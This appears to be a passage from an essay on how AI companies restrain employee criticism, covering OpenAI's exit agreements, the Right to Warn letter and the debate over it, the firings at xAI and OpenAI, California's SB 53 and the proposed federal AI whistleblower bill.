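Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. His signature does not prove that he lied, since chief executives do sign long legal documents without taking in every clause, but it makes it hard to argue that he had no part in the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month before the story.

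OpenAI then dropped most of the terms Piper had exposed. It promised not to cancel vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It said only that it did not expect to change its practice of letting former employees sell at the same price in tender offers.

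The release did not immediately free everyone to talk. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, received an email ending his promise not to criticise OpenAI, but he noticed that he was still barred from revealing that he had made the promise. He asked the company for permission to reveal it, and the company agreed.

OpenAI also left its confidentiality rules in place. Beth Barnes, who left the company and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought these rules did more than the non-disparagement clause to keep lab staff quiet. She argued that a non-disclosure agreement already covers criticism based on what a person saw at work, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information. De Kraker said his ranking used only public information.

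### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 4 June. Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Seven signers gave their names, including Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

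The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share it. Until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them. Whistleblower protection did not solve the problem, because it mostly covers reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal. They therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

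1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take such concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
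4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most demanding for a company, and the signers limited it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. If a company has no such process, they wanted staff to remain free to go public.

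Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* gives the terms fairly precise meanings. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. A trade secret is information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public. Suppose a manager sends an email cancelling a safety test to meet a launch date. The email is confidential, but it is not a trade secret, because a competitor could not use it to build a model. An employee who had tried the proper channels without success could publish it under the fourth principle.

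### The objection about trust

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signers had asked for a route to regulators and an independent body as well as to the company's board, which neither measure provided.

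Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made a more substantial objection, which thezvi quotes. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage trust. By his account, lab employees had long been free to talk in public about AI destroying humanity, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would have less influence over the launches that worried them.

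Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions, even though they knew she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is some evidence against Achiam's prediction, but Askell was describing objections inside the company, and it is easier to trust a colleague who might object in a meeting than one who might publish what was discussed there.

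Hilton defended the letter by arguing that the public cannot check whether a company keeps its safety promises. An employee who sees it break one may have nobody to tell except the company. Achiam's narrower proposal, a right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material, would not help that employee, because the fact that the company broke its promise is confidential.

"Carte blanche" exaggerates what the signers wanted, given the limits they accepted. But they did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and in practice the employee would often decide. Thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He preferred to rely on people breaking the rules in an extreme case and accepting the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue them.

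### The principles applied to De Kraker's post

De Kraker published his ranking eight months after the letter, and none of its four principles covers it. The principles protect people who raise concerns about risk, and he had only guessed that Grok 3 would come fourth at coding. The protection for public criticism would otherwise fit him best, since he gave away no trade secret. The principle about vested equity is also limited to concerns about risk, and no report mentions that he had equity at stake.

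An anonymous channel to the board would have been useless for De Kraker's list of coding models. It might have suited his later complaint that middle managers were hiding xAI's basic problems from Musk, but the letter's signers wanted the channel for reporting risks, not poor management.

The fourth principle fits De Kraker's case worst, because whistleblowers who rely on it admit that they disclosed something confidential and argue that the danger justified it. De Kraker argued that he had disclosed nothing confidential. If he was wrong, he could not cite a danger to justify the disclosure.

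Like the signers of the Right to Warn letter, De Kraker believes a company should tolerate open criticism from its staff. The signers had a strong reason, because the public may need a warning to protect itself. De Kraker's reason is weaker, since programmers choosing a model could manage without his guess. But a company loses very little by tolerating a post like his, so even a weak reason may be enough.

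An indirect argument also supports De Kraker. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US government report which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting wrongdoing even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. Similarly, someone who has seen a colleague threatened over a coding list may well keep quiet about a safety problem. Nobody has shown that this happened at xAI, and a company could avoid the effect by writing clear rules that still prohibit posts like De Kraker's.

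The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, resembles De Kraker's case more closely than Kokotajlo's does. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about OpenAI's weak security against espionage and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says the company gave him a warning and later fired him, officially for leaking a document that he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028, which he said was already public. Like De Kraker, he says his employer called public information confidential and had another motive. In Aschenbrenner's case, someone allegedly admitted the motive, telling him that without the memo he would have received only a warning. Thezvi found no response from OpenAI more than a week after Aschenbrenner went public,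 but cautioned that this was one side of the story.

| | De Kraker, xAI | Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Aschenbrenner, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of speech | Opinion about a product | Future criticism of the company | Security warning to the board; document shared with outsiders |
| Restraint used | Demand to delete a post | Lifelong non-disparagement clause | Warning, then dismissal for leaking |
| What he stood to lose | His job | Nearly $2 million in vested equity | His job and close to $1 million in equity |
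| Public interest claimed | Free speech in general | Warning about dangerous AI | Protecting AI from foreign spies |

### Whistleblower law since the letter

Legislators have since adopted part of what the signers asked for. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects all employees who report violations of the law itself. A smaller group, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report catastrophic risks that don't involve a violation of law. LawAI considers it unclear exactly who belongs to this group.

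The California Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage (*California § 1107*, 2025). A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate (*California § 1107.1*, 2025). Covered employees can sue over retaliation, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

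Many people who work on AI models fall outside these rules. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The exclusion of contractors matters at a company like xAI, where they have helped train Grok. As a member of the human data team, De Kraker would probably not have been a covered employee even if the law had been in force and he had seen a danger.

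The proposed federal law would cover more people and more risks. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, and a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who won a retaliation claim would get their job back and double their lost pay. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

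The federal bill would do more for someone like Kokotajlo, who feared a danger that was not yet illegal. But Sayidali and colleagues doubt that its wording clearly covers the cancellation of vested equity, and they want Congress to add a sentence saying that it does. They add that a company could still ask staff to sign a gagging agreement, which would prove unenforceable only if someone broke it and a dispute followed. In finance, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company merely for imposing such an agreement, and one such penalty was $18 million. These criticisms come from campaigners who support the bill. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which also wants Congress to pass it, preferably in a stronger form (AIWI 2026).

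Neither measure gives employees the right to go public, which the letter asked for. The federal bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, and California's list of recipients is similar. Neither covers a post on X, even one that warns of a disaster. Legislators may have accepted something like Achiam's objection, since an official can examine confidential information without handing it to competitors. However, the employee has to trust the official to act.

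The federal bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Its best chance of passing may be through the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment in June. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Their summary covers Asia policy, so it does not show whether the amendment survived.

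### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Kim's suit concerns the kind of speech that the signers wanted to protect. He joined xAI in 2024, the same year as De Kraker, but rose to a leadership position within months. He alleges that he repeatedly pressed for safeguards on Grok, that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them, and that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on safety to company leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he filed the suit on 9 June 2026, shortly after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, named him its president. He is suing xAI and its owner SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. When the report appeared, neither company had commented and his allegations were untested.

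Kim raised his concerns inside the company, so xAI cannot easily use confidentiality as a defense. He is more likely to face the problem the signers described, which is that the law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dismissed him. His lawyers seem to have anticipated the problem, because they claim in the complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A court may find that a prediction of future crimes is too different from a report of an actual one to be protected.

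He will also have to show why xAI fired him, which is often the hardest part of a retaliation case. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the allegation, and outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

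Like De Kraker, Kim blames someone below Musk. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. The two men left seven months apart, and both describe managers acting against Musk's stated wishes, which makes each account slightly more credible. But both also had reasons to spare Musk. De Kraker admired him, and Kim's case is stronger if his warnings matched what Musk had asked for. Kim's suit could force xAI to produce internal documents about why it dismissed him. De Kraker is not known to have sued, so xAI has never had to explain the deletion demand.
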